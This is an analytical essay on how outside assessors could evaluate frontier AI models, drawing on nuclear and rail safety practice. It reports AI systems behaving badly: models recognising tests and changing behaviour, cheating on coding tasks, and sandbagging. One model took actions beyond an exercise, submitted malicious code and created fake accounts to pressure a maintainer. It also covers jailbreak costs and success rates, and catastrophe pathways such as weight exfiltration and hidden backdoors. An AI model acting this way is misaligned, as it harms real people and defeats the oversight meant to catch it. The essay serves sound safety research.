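In the spring of 2026, a more capable Anthropic model was already in use by the time METR published one of its reviews. Anthropic's risk reports set out its argument about how much risk its models pose, and are the nearest thing it has to a safety case. METR first reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's report was dated 11 February, and METR published its review on 12 March, while Opus 4.6 was still the company's leading model. METR then reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk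 report that deals with models automating research and development, and published that review on 8 May. In April, Anthropic had given selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. METR's conclusion applied only to "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model", so it did not cover Mythos Preview.

The review was still somewhat useful, because customers were still using Opus 4.6 and Anthropic could apply METR's criticisms of its methods to later reports. But in May, anyone who wanted an outside opinion on Anthropic's most capable model did not get one. In both reviews, METR had relied partly on evidence from after the release, including weeks of public use without a major incident. The delay gave METR better evidence, but only because the public had already been exposed to any risk from the models.

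An assessor can also arrive after the developer has made the important design choices. The Office for Nuclear Regulation wants to meet designers early because they can change a proposal more easily than a plant under construction or an expensive component already manufactured. But it declines some immature designs, partly to avoid becoming part of the vendor's design process.

AI developers make many of their most important choices before there is a finished model to test. For example, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, lists a disclosure that training had exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure. A model that gets higher marks for reasoning that looks good may learn to write reassuring reasoning, which is less useful to anyone monitoring it. An assessor who discovers this after training can recommend closer monitoring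 or a delay, but cannot remove the effect without more training. An assessor who had seen the training plan could have objected while it was still easy to change.

OpenAI has begun to bring in outside assessors sooner. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work in a secure environment on the company's premises. They examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. On-site assessors can follow a model as it develops, but they may end up judging their own advice, like a rail assessor who suggests a fix.

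### Why a gate at release comes too late

Rail, nuclear and aviation regulators can put their main check before entry into service because most of the danger starts then; a reactor cannot melt down before it has fuel, for example. But an AI model can do harm as soon as its developer's staff let it use tools, which may be well before any customer sees it. It could damage the company's own systems, or weaken the safety research that staff will rely on to judge the next model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested at OpenAI.

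Some models are never released. The August risk report covers Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model and intends only for its own use. An assessor whose authority began at release would never examine Model 2, even though Anthropic may use it to help build the models it does release.

OpenAI's rules have moved towards earlier checks. Its *Updating our preparedness framework* (2025) already required safeguards during development for models with "Critical" capability, the highest level, but only before deployment for models at the "High" level below. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases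 for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the three stages of safeguards the company had in place by November. During research, staff confine the model to isolated environments. Before and during internal use, they test its alignment and watch its behaviour closely. For external use, they add protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI now monitors all internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

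This is close to the nuclear practice of hold points, and it adds checks at points that a release gate does not cover. However, OpenAI conducts these reviews itself. Under the 2025 framework, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision, whereas a nuclear operator cannot lift a regulator's hold point by itself.

Release can also happen in stages. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns. A staggered release could give assessors the kind of evidence that METR found useful while exposing fewer people to the model. But assessors would learn little about rare failures, because a few customers would encounter few of them, and staggering would not address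 the period of internal use.

### Safety cases that developers keep up to date

If models change faster than assessors can write reports, one answer is to make the safety case easier to revise. Cârlan and colleagues proposed this in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), borrowing methods used for self-driving cars. They point out that other industries usually write the safety case before deployment and seldom update it, partly because revising it by hand takes a lot of work.

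1. The developer writes the safety case in a form that software can check, with links from each claim to the claims and evidence that support it.
2. It attaches measurable indicators to the claims. Cârlan and colleagues take this idea from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles.
3. It sets a threshold for each indicator, beyond which the claim may no longer hold.
4. As test results, monitoring data and incident reports come in, software compares them with the thresholds. When one is crossed, it flags the claim and everything that depends on it.
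5. Staff investigate the flagged part and revise it, and whoever is responsible for the model decides whether people can go on using it in the meantime.

Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the method on a safety case about offensive cyber capabilities. A simplified version might rest on an inability argument, which holds that a model lacks the capability to cause a harm. Suppose the developer claims that its model cannot help a novice break into a company's network. The indicator is the model's success rate on 200 hacking tasks, and the threshold is 10%. In March the model solves 12, or 6%. In June a new scaffold raises this to 28, or 14%, and the software flags the claim. The developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to help, so it adds and tests a filter, then writes a new argument that depends on it. The assessor reads the revised branch and can skip the section on the physical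 security of the servers.

That saves significant time for an assessor who has two weeks. It saves less after a round of training, because the developer has to measure every indicator again. Automated tests can do much of that overnight, but someone has to decide whether they are still good tests.

The software also cannot flag a hazard unless someone has defined an indicator for it. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models had internet access that Anthropic had not intended, and broke into real websites. As thezvi stresses, Anthropic discovered this only through a large retrospective review it began after the events at OpenAI. An indicator for unintended connections would have helped if someone had thought to include one.

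An indicator can also stay below its threshold while the claim becomes false. A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly, and a model with published weights may cause harm that never appears in the developer's data. If the original argument was wrong, it will still be wrong after the software updates it. Cârlan and colleagues accept this, and say that the correctness of the initial argument is still most important, especially for the most severe risks.

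An outside assessor should have to approve any change to a developer's risk thresholds before it takes effect. Anthropic changed the wording of its thresholds in its August report, and thezvi expects any leading company to adjust a threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way. Some adjustments will be sensible, but a threshold can't serve as an automatic trigger if the developer can move it on the day its model crosses it.

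### Safety margins and fixed review dates

A developer could instead use a safety margin, like the one in the EU's code of practice, so that each verdict also covers the next model or two. If the margin is *M* points on a capability scale and models improve by *g* points a month, the verdict should remain valid for *M*/*g* months. For example, a margin of six points would last four months if models improved by 1.5 points a month.

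Progress is uneven over time and across skills. On a general capability index in Anthropic's August report, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, the score rose from 50.3% to 62.8%. A verdict with a four-month margin on the general index would have looked safe, even though the model had become much better at the work most relevant to claims about automated research. The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger still. thezvi puts it at several release cycles' worth of progress, so a margin based on the average rate would probably have failed then.

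Margins therefore suit safeguards better than inability arguments. A developer can build stronger safeguards than today's model requires, but it cannot keep claiming that models lack an ability once they are close to acquiring it.

With fixed review dates, nobody has to predict progress, assessors can plan their staffing, and the developer does not decide whether a change is important enough to report. Anthropic's periodic reports also cover models that it uses only internally. But if a developer launches a model every ten weeks and assessors visit every six months, two or three models will appear between visits. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages and covered events only up to 15 July. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can request an outside review, had not asked for one. Regular dates are a useful backstop for gradual changes that never cross a threshold, but a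 large jump in capability needs its own review.

### Slowing development

The remaining option is to give assessors more time by developing models more slowly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the growth in capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, he announced two steps by Anthropic.

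Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and Anthropic delayed it to improve alignment and the security of the weights. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. The essay proposes laws that would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

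Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, expect the two steps to have modest effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues while pretraining waits. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these figures are medians of wide distributions.

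Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that researchers lose little during the wait because they keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless.

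These forecasts measure how long the world has to prepare for much more powerful AI. Assessors are concerned with how many days they have to examine a model before someone relies on it. Apollo had about 14 days with Opus 4.6, which was too short. METR's sabotage review took 29 days from the date of Anthropic's report, so a sixty-day wait would have been enough. A waiting period that hardly changes the forecasts could therefore still greatly improve assessments.

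The six-week delay comes before training, when an outsider could still influence the design. This helps only if Anthropic shows an outsider its plans. The 14-day wait starts only after training, and the company can still use the model for other internal work during that time.

Neither measure requires the assessor to finish before the next stage begins. A reactor vendor that answers the regulator's questions slowly delays its own reactor, but a developer that is slow to answer its assessor can still proceed when the 14-day wait ends.

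## Hazards created by attackers and misusers

An assessor with enough time can study how a system might fail by accident. But some of the worst harms from frontier AI would come from people who set out to cause them, and who keep looking for new ways to do so after the assessment ends.

Engineers of critical systems usually treat accidents and attacks as separate subjects. Bloomfield and Rushby define safety in terms of the harm a system may do to its environment, and security in terms of the harm the environment may do to the system. A train hitting a car at a level crossing is a safety problem, and the theft of signalling cable is a security problem. The two overlap if someone causes a collision by tampering with the signals, but that person must first damage or take over the railway's equipment.

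Misuse of an AI model does not require that step. Someone types a request, and the model's answer helps that person harm somebody else. The model is undamaged and may be working very well. The cause comes from outside, as in a security problem, but the harm falls on the public, as in a safety problem.

Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning suspicious accounts. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, so an attacker does not need a new one for each request.

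### A failure rate depends on who is asking

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in a million randomly chosen prompts, ordinary users will rarely see the fault. But someone who finds a prompt that triggers it can reuse that prompt and trigger the fault nearly every time. If they post the prompt online, anyone who copies it can do the same. A relay in a reactor does not fail more often because people have learned how it fails. The 3/*n* bound on failure rates does not hold against attackers because they choose their inputs deliberately.

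Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, the November 2026 figures were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Someone who made 50 independent attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, but real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer than 50, and the developer may ban a clumsy one after five. The percentages help compare models, but an assessor cannot work out how often misuse will succeed without knowing how hard people will try.

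### How nuclear regulators limit the attacker

Nuclear and aviation regulators have spent decades planning for attackers. Airliners have reinforced cockpit doors, and nuclear plants have fences and armed guards. Why couldn't an AI assessor use the same methods?

In Britain, the government decides which attackers a nuclear plant must withstand and describes them in a design basis threat. This is the security counterpart of the design basis events that engineers use for earthquakes and floods. An invented example might specify a certain number of intruders with particular weapons, a vehicle and help from one employee. The government classifies the real one as secret and restricts it to British and American readers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation therefore warns that reactor vendors may need to hire a British engineering consultancy for some of the security work.

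The vendor uses the threat to identify the plant's vital areas, where sabotage could have serious radiological consequences. The vendor also identifies the computer systems that matter for safety and assesses how to protect them from cyberattack. The regulator expects several layers of protection, preferably independent of one another, and stronger protection where theft or sabotage would do more harm.

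These layers work by delaying intruders until armed officers arrive. Suppose sensors detect intruders at the outer fence, the walls and locked doors inside it delay them for 15 minutes, and officers arrive in eight. The plant can withstand the attack even though the intruders could eventually break through every barrier. An inspector can check this by testing the doors and timing the officers.

The inspector's check is meaningful because attackers face practical limits. They have to come to one place, in limited numbers, with whatever they can carry. They cannot rehearse on the real plant, because a failed attempt would probably end in arrest. Breaking into one plant also does not give them access to every other plant.

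### Which limits remain for AI

AI developers lose some or all of these limits, depending on who holds the model's weights.

| Limit on the attacker | Nuclear plant | Model on the developer's servers | Stolen weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must reach a protected site | Yes | No | Only for the theft | No |
| Risks detection at each attempt | Yes | Partly, through logs and account bans | Only during the theft | No |
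| Cannot easily pass a successful method to others | Mostly | No, until the developer blocks the method | No | No |
| Defender can repair or shut down the system | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In place of a physical fence, a company that hosts its own model can check users' identities, block a jailbreak and withdraw the model altogether. In 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 worldwide after a period when it was unavailable. Developers can also restrict their most dangerous capabilities to selected users. OpenAI says it can reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological abilities of its GPT-5.6 models for trusted defenders. This is the closest AI equivalent of a locked area inside a plant, and an assessor can check who has access.

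Protecting weights from theft is a more familiar problem. The weights are on computers in particular buildings, so a government could write a design basis threat covering burglars, hackers and corrupt employees. But if thieves succeed, the developer cannot see what they do with the model.

Safeguards are weakest on models whose weights are published. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and that the developer cannot patch weaknesses in other people's copies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies (2025) said open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) adds that nobody can effectively take an open-weight model offline, so its safety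 case may need to cover risks further into the future.

When a model's weights are published, an assessor should therefore give little credit to safeguards that users can remove. The developer would instead have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that society can cope with misuse. The UK AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that removing certain training data can keep a model from learning some harmful skills, but it is unclear how well this works in practice.

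### Effort as a measure of protection

A rule that a hosted model must have no jailbreaks would be simple, but probably no model could meet it. While Fable 5 was unavailable, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a report that listed making Anthropic's models impossible to jailbreak as one option, and conceded that perfect resistance may be unattainable. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

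Testers have therefore started to measure how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests related to biological misuse. An expert took ten minutes to break the first system's safeguards using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

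Protection varies greatly even within one model. Davies reported that safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to bypass, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a newer, more capable model is better protected, or that strong results on biology also hold for cyberattacks.

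In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every field tested, and $24 was enough for cyber misuse alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. It describes its ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health", because it tested only some attacks and a skilled attacker could do better.

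These measurements give assessors something to compare, but they mostly reflect the effort needed to find a jailbreak for the first time. An attack that takes an expert seven hours to develop may take the next person a few minutes to copy. How quickly the developer blocks a jailbreak can therefore matter as much as how hard it was to find.

Automation makes hours of human work a less reliable measure of how difficult an attack is. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. An assessor would need to know how much computing an attacker could afford, as well as how much skill the attack requires.

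People also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. In June 2026, SecurityWeek's Eduard Kovacs reported on a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic has since drafted a framework for rating how severe jailbreaks are. Such ratings would be more convincing if someone other than the developer assigned them, because a developer has an interest in calling a jailbreak harmless.

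Figures for the effort needed to misuse one model also don't account for other models, since a person who fails with Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5. Good safeguards still help when the protected model can do something that others cannot. They give defenders time to prepare before the ability becomes cheap and widely available, a delay the institute calls an "adaptation buffer".

### From hours of red teaming to expected harm

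An assessor still has to decide whether seven hours, or $14,000, is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could answer that question. The developer cannot use an inability argument, because its model would be dangerous without safeguards. It claims instead that, with safeguards, the model adds no more than a threshold of expected harm, *T*, which could be measured in deaths or money per year.

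1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a misuser would need to ask.
2. A red team tries to get answers. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The result is a curve for each tester showing how many requests they fulfilled against the time they spent evading safeguards.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. It does not actually ban the testers, since this would slow the study down. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty, which a separate team estimates by trying to get around the identity checks.
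4. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate how much longer a misuser's project would take because of the safeguards.
5. It uses an "uplift model" to convert this delay into expected harm, then subtracts the harm that would occur if the assistant did not exist.

The calculation in the last step is:

Expected yearly harm = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards change *p*(*t*). If a person needs *r* answers and can use *Q* answers a day, the work takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading the safeguards.

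As a simplified illustration, suppose 100 people a year attempt a damaging cyberattack. Each has a 10% chance of success if they do a certain amount of work, and no chance if they give up earlier.

| Situation | Time needed | People who persist | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 12 months | 1 | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 3 months | 40 | 4 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 6 months | 5 | 0.5 |

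The protected assistant adds 0.4 successful attacks a year. If each causes $100 million of damage, the added harm is $40 million a year, and the developer can release the model if *T* is $50 million.

The red team keeps working after release, and its members may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as real misusers might. If the estimated risk is heading above *T*, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues test this deadline by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly appears and makes the safeguards useless. In their simulation, risk rises gradually because misusers still have weeks or months of work to do, and it takes three months to pass *T*. The same reasoning applies to the nuclear plant, where the officers must arrive before the intruders get through the doors.

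Some developers already do parts of this. Anthropic pays for reports of universal jailbreaks, hires companies to watch public forums and black markets, and has prepared several ways to respond quickly.

### Where the argument is weakest

The least reliable step is converting the delay into an estimate of harm. The red team measures how long it takes to evade the safeguards, but experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage they will do. In the invented example, if ten people persisted for six months instead of five, the added harm would be $90 million and the model would fail. Nobody has good data on how long people planning catastrophes will persist, so an honest developer could defend either number.

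Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for their safety case because a numerical one would make it look more rigorous than current methods allow. An assessor could take a middle course by asking what must be true for the claim to hold. In the example, the claim holds only if no more than six people in 100 persist. Experts on crime and terrorism can debate that condition more usefully than a total of $40 million.

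The one-month deadline works only for slow attacks that the developer notices. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private may finish an attack before the red team finds the jailbreak. An AI agent that carries out a cyberattack itself could also need far less time than a person following its advice. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and the jailbreak worked on multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too long if a jailbreak could lead to large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open question.

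The example also covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A criminal gang with more money and experience would fall outside the calculation. This definition works like the design basis threat for a reactor, except that the developer chooses it rather than the state. The state could make this choice for AI too, by specifying the attackers' skill, budget and computing power. Developers would then have less room to choose an attacker whom their safeguards can already stop.

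### One safety case or two

The safety case also assumes that the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support this with the developer's procedures and a judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights could remove them all at once. The misuse argument therefore depends on an argument about the security of the developer's computers, and specialists disagree about whether the two arguments belong together.

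Bloomfield and Rushby favour combining safety and security cases, since an attack on a system can end up harming the public. They cite guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, whose slogan is "if it's not secure it's not safe". Feakins and colleagues are more sceptical. They write that safety and security cases have historically been separate despite efforts to integrate them, especially in defence, and that a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers. They also cite research by Alexander and colleagues that found practical difficulties in moving from safety cases to security cases.

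In British nuclear regulation, a reactor vendor submits a security report separate from its safety case. The vendor must achieve protective outcomes based on the consequences of theft or sabotage, and the rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable does not apply to the security report. But security inspectors consult colleagues who study hazards, control systems and plant faults, and use some of their findings as formal inputs to the security assessment.

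A confidential security report would be a suitable place for a developer to describe how it protects model weights. The safety case could then rely on the assessor's conclusion without revealing where the defences are weak. Misuse through the public interface belongs in the safety case itself, because it is one of the main ways a working model could harm people. The assessor would need to see the successful jailbreaks, but the published version could say how much effort they took and leave out the instructions.

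## Hazards from the system's own goals

An assessor of frontier AI has to consider whether the model might work against the people testing it. The designers of a nuclear plant don't have this problem with the reactor, though they do plan for intruders, hackers and corrupt employees.

An AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour as a result. It might notice a password left in an oddly convenient place, or a customer whose company doesn't exist. The assessor then learns how the model behaves when it suspects a test, but has to guess how it behaves otherwise. A reactor doesn't pose this problem, though its staff might behave differently when an inspector is present.

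Ordinary machines can detect tests too, if someone designs them to. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during it. But engineers had written that behaviour into the code, where investigators could look for it. A model can learn a similar ability in training without anyone intending it, and nobody knows which weights to inspect.

In this section, a model has a goal if its choices tend towards some outcome across many different situations, whether or not it has feelings. A model is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developer intended. A model can notice a test without being misaligned, just as most learner drivers know when an examiner is in the car. But if a model is misaligned and also notices the test, the assessor's results may be unreliable.

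Developers have begun to list what such a model might do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers models with powerful access inside an organisation, and a blog post about it, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, sets out the report's eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research or actively sabotage it. It could help later misaligned models by hiding back doors in code or poisoning their training data. It could copy its own weights to outside computers or run unmonitored inside the company. It could also interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments. Anthropic's argument that the list is complete amounts to having tried hard to think of other pathways, which the post finds unsatisfying.

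### How much a passed test is worth

An invented example shows how test recognition weakens evidence. Suppose an assessor thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Safe models pass a certain test 95% of the time, and unsafe ones pass it 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 855 of the 900 safe ones and 20 of the 100 unsafe ones pass. So 20 of the 875 models that pass are unsafe, and a pass lowers the probability that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 2%.

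If half of the unsafe models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, those 50 all pass, and so do ten of the other 50. With 60 unsafe models among 915 passes, the probability that a model that passes is unsafe falls only to about 7%. If every unsafe model recognises the test, all 100 pass. The probability stays at about 10%, so the assessor learns nothing from the pass.

In general, let *π* be the probability that the model is unsafe before the test, *s* the pass rate of safe models, *q* the pass rate of unsafe models that don't recognise the test, and *r* the share of unsafe models that do. Then:

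P(unsafe, given a pass) = *πu* / (*πu* + (1 − *π*)*s*), where *u* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*q*

Running more tests of the same kind does not solve the problem. The next table adds a second test with the same pass rates, on the assumption that a model that recognises one test also recognises the other.

| Unsafe models that recognise the tests | Probability unsafe after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
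| None | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Half | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| All | 10.5% | 11.0% |

The second pass cuts the risk by more than three-quarters if no model recognises the tests, but makes almost no difference if half of the unsafe models do, because nearly all the unsafe models that remain after the first pass are ones that no test of this kind will catch. The assessor would then do better to spend the money on one test that is harder to recognise. A failure is still informative. If half of the unsafe models recognise the first test, 40 unsafe and 45 safe models fail it, so a failure raises the probability that a model is unsafe from 10% to 47%.

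### Current measurements

The share *r* is the only figure in this example that nobody can measure, because it describes unsafe models that conceal that they are unsafe. In the models they have, testers can measure evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This figure covers only tests. If the model also considered this possibility in 95% of real tasks, doing so would hardly help it distinguish tests from real tasks.

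Anthropic's own measurement is narrower. Investigators use interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity in transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to the Mythos 5.2 system card as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that the card gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect this awareness has, so a reader cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

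Anthropic had disclosed a little more about Claude Opus 4.6. Upstox, an Indian financial news service, reported that the model's suspicion that it was being tested had a "moderate effect" on its alignment-related behaviour and generally made it more compliant. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research had too little time with the model and also cited the model's awareness of being evaluated as a reason it could not assess alignment properly.

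A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how large the effect can be. Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs on a coding task with an obvious opportunity to do so. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on almost none of the other traps in peralice's benchmark, but it exploited a flawed scoring system in an ordinary programming task. An assessor who had seen only the benchmark would have wrongly concluded that the model was unusually honest. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

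None of this is evidence of a hidden aim. Training may have penalised cheating in tasks that look like traps but missed it in others, which would produce the same pattern in a model whose only aim was a good score. A low measured rate of evaluation awareness would not rule out a hidden aim either, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found in June that Mythos 5 sometimes did this.

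Researchers can study how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by altering that awareness and watching what changes. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, reported that removing this awareness made models do more covert harm, and adding it made them do less. Such results suggest that ordinary tests make models look safer than they are.

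The bias can also work in the opposite direction. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, though AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) then replayed the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

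A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it assumes that nobody can get hurt. Because the bias can go either way, an assessor can't correct for it by marking every result down. Even experienced assessors disagree about what a good result means. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in later tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

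### Google DeepMind's inability argument

If tests of a model's intentions are unreliable, a developer can use an inability argument instead. The developer assumes the worst about the model's aims, much as nuclear designers assume the worst single failure, and relies only on what the model cannot do.

The best-known example concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Google DeepMind published it in May 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al.) and applied it to the internal use of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) summarises the argument as follows.

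1. To cause severe harm in this deployment, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks one or the other.
3. The model therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth here means a model's ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Situational awareness means its ability to reason about itself, its surroundings and its deployment, and to use what it works out. DeepMind considered three ways a model inside the company might do damage: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and distorting decisions. It argued that the model would need exceptional stealth because ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. A model under comparable oversight would, on this argument, have to be as skilled as those employees.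 Barrett and colleagues dispute this, partly because ordinary software mistakes have caused enormous losses without any stealth.

The evidence for the second step comes from 16 evaluations, five of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. A situational awareness evaluation might give the model a job that it cannot finish within its time limit, to test whether it finds and edits the file that sets the limit. None of the frontier models that DeepMind tested showed a concerning level of either ability. Phuong and colleagues conclude that a model which fails these tasks is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming.

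A strength of the argument is that it still holds if the model has only one of the two abilities. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the model lacks the stealth and 80% sure that it lacks the situational awareness. If the two judgements were independent, the chance that it had both would be 2%. But both rest on similar tests of the same model, so a single cause could make both wrong, as a fire can disable two shutdown channels. In the worst case, that chance would be 10%.

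One such cause is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Capability tests are harder to fake than tests of good intentions because a model cannot solve a problem that is beyond it, but a capable model can always fail on purpose. DeepMind's argument partly addresses this. To sandbag convincingly, a model would have to recognise the test and hide why it failed, and these are the abilities being tested, so a model that lacks them can't fake its score. However, a model that is good at both could get the same low score, so the tests give the least assurance about the most dangerous models. Developers can reduce the doubt by training a copy of the model to succeed at the tasks, or by checking whether its score is oddly lower than those of weaker models.

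### Why inability arguments expire

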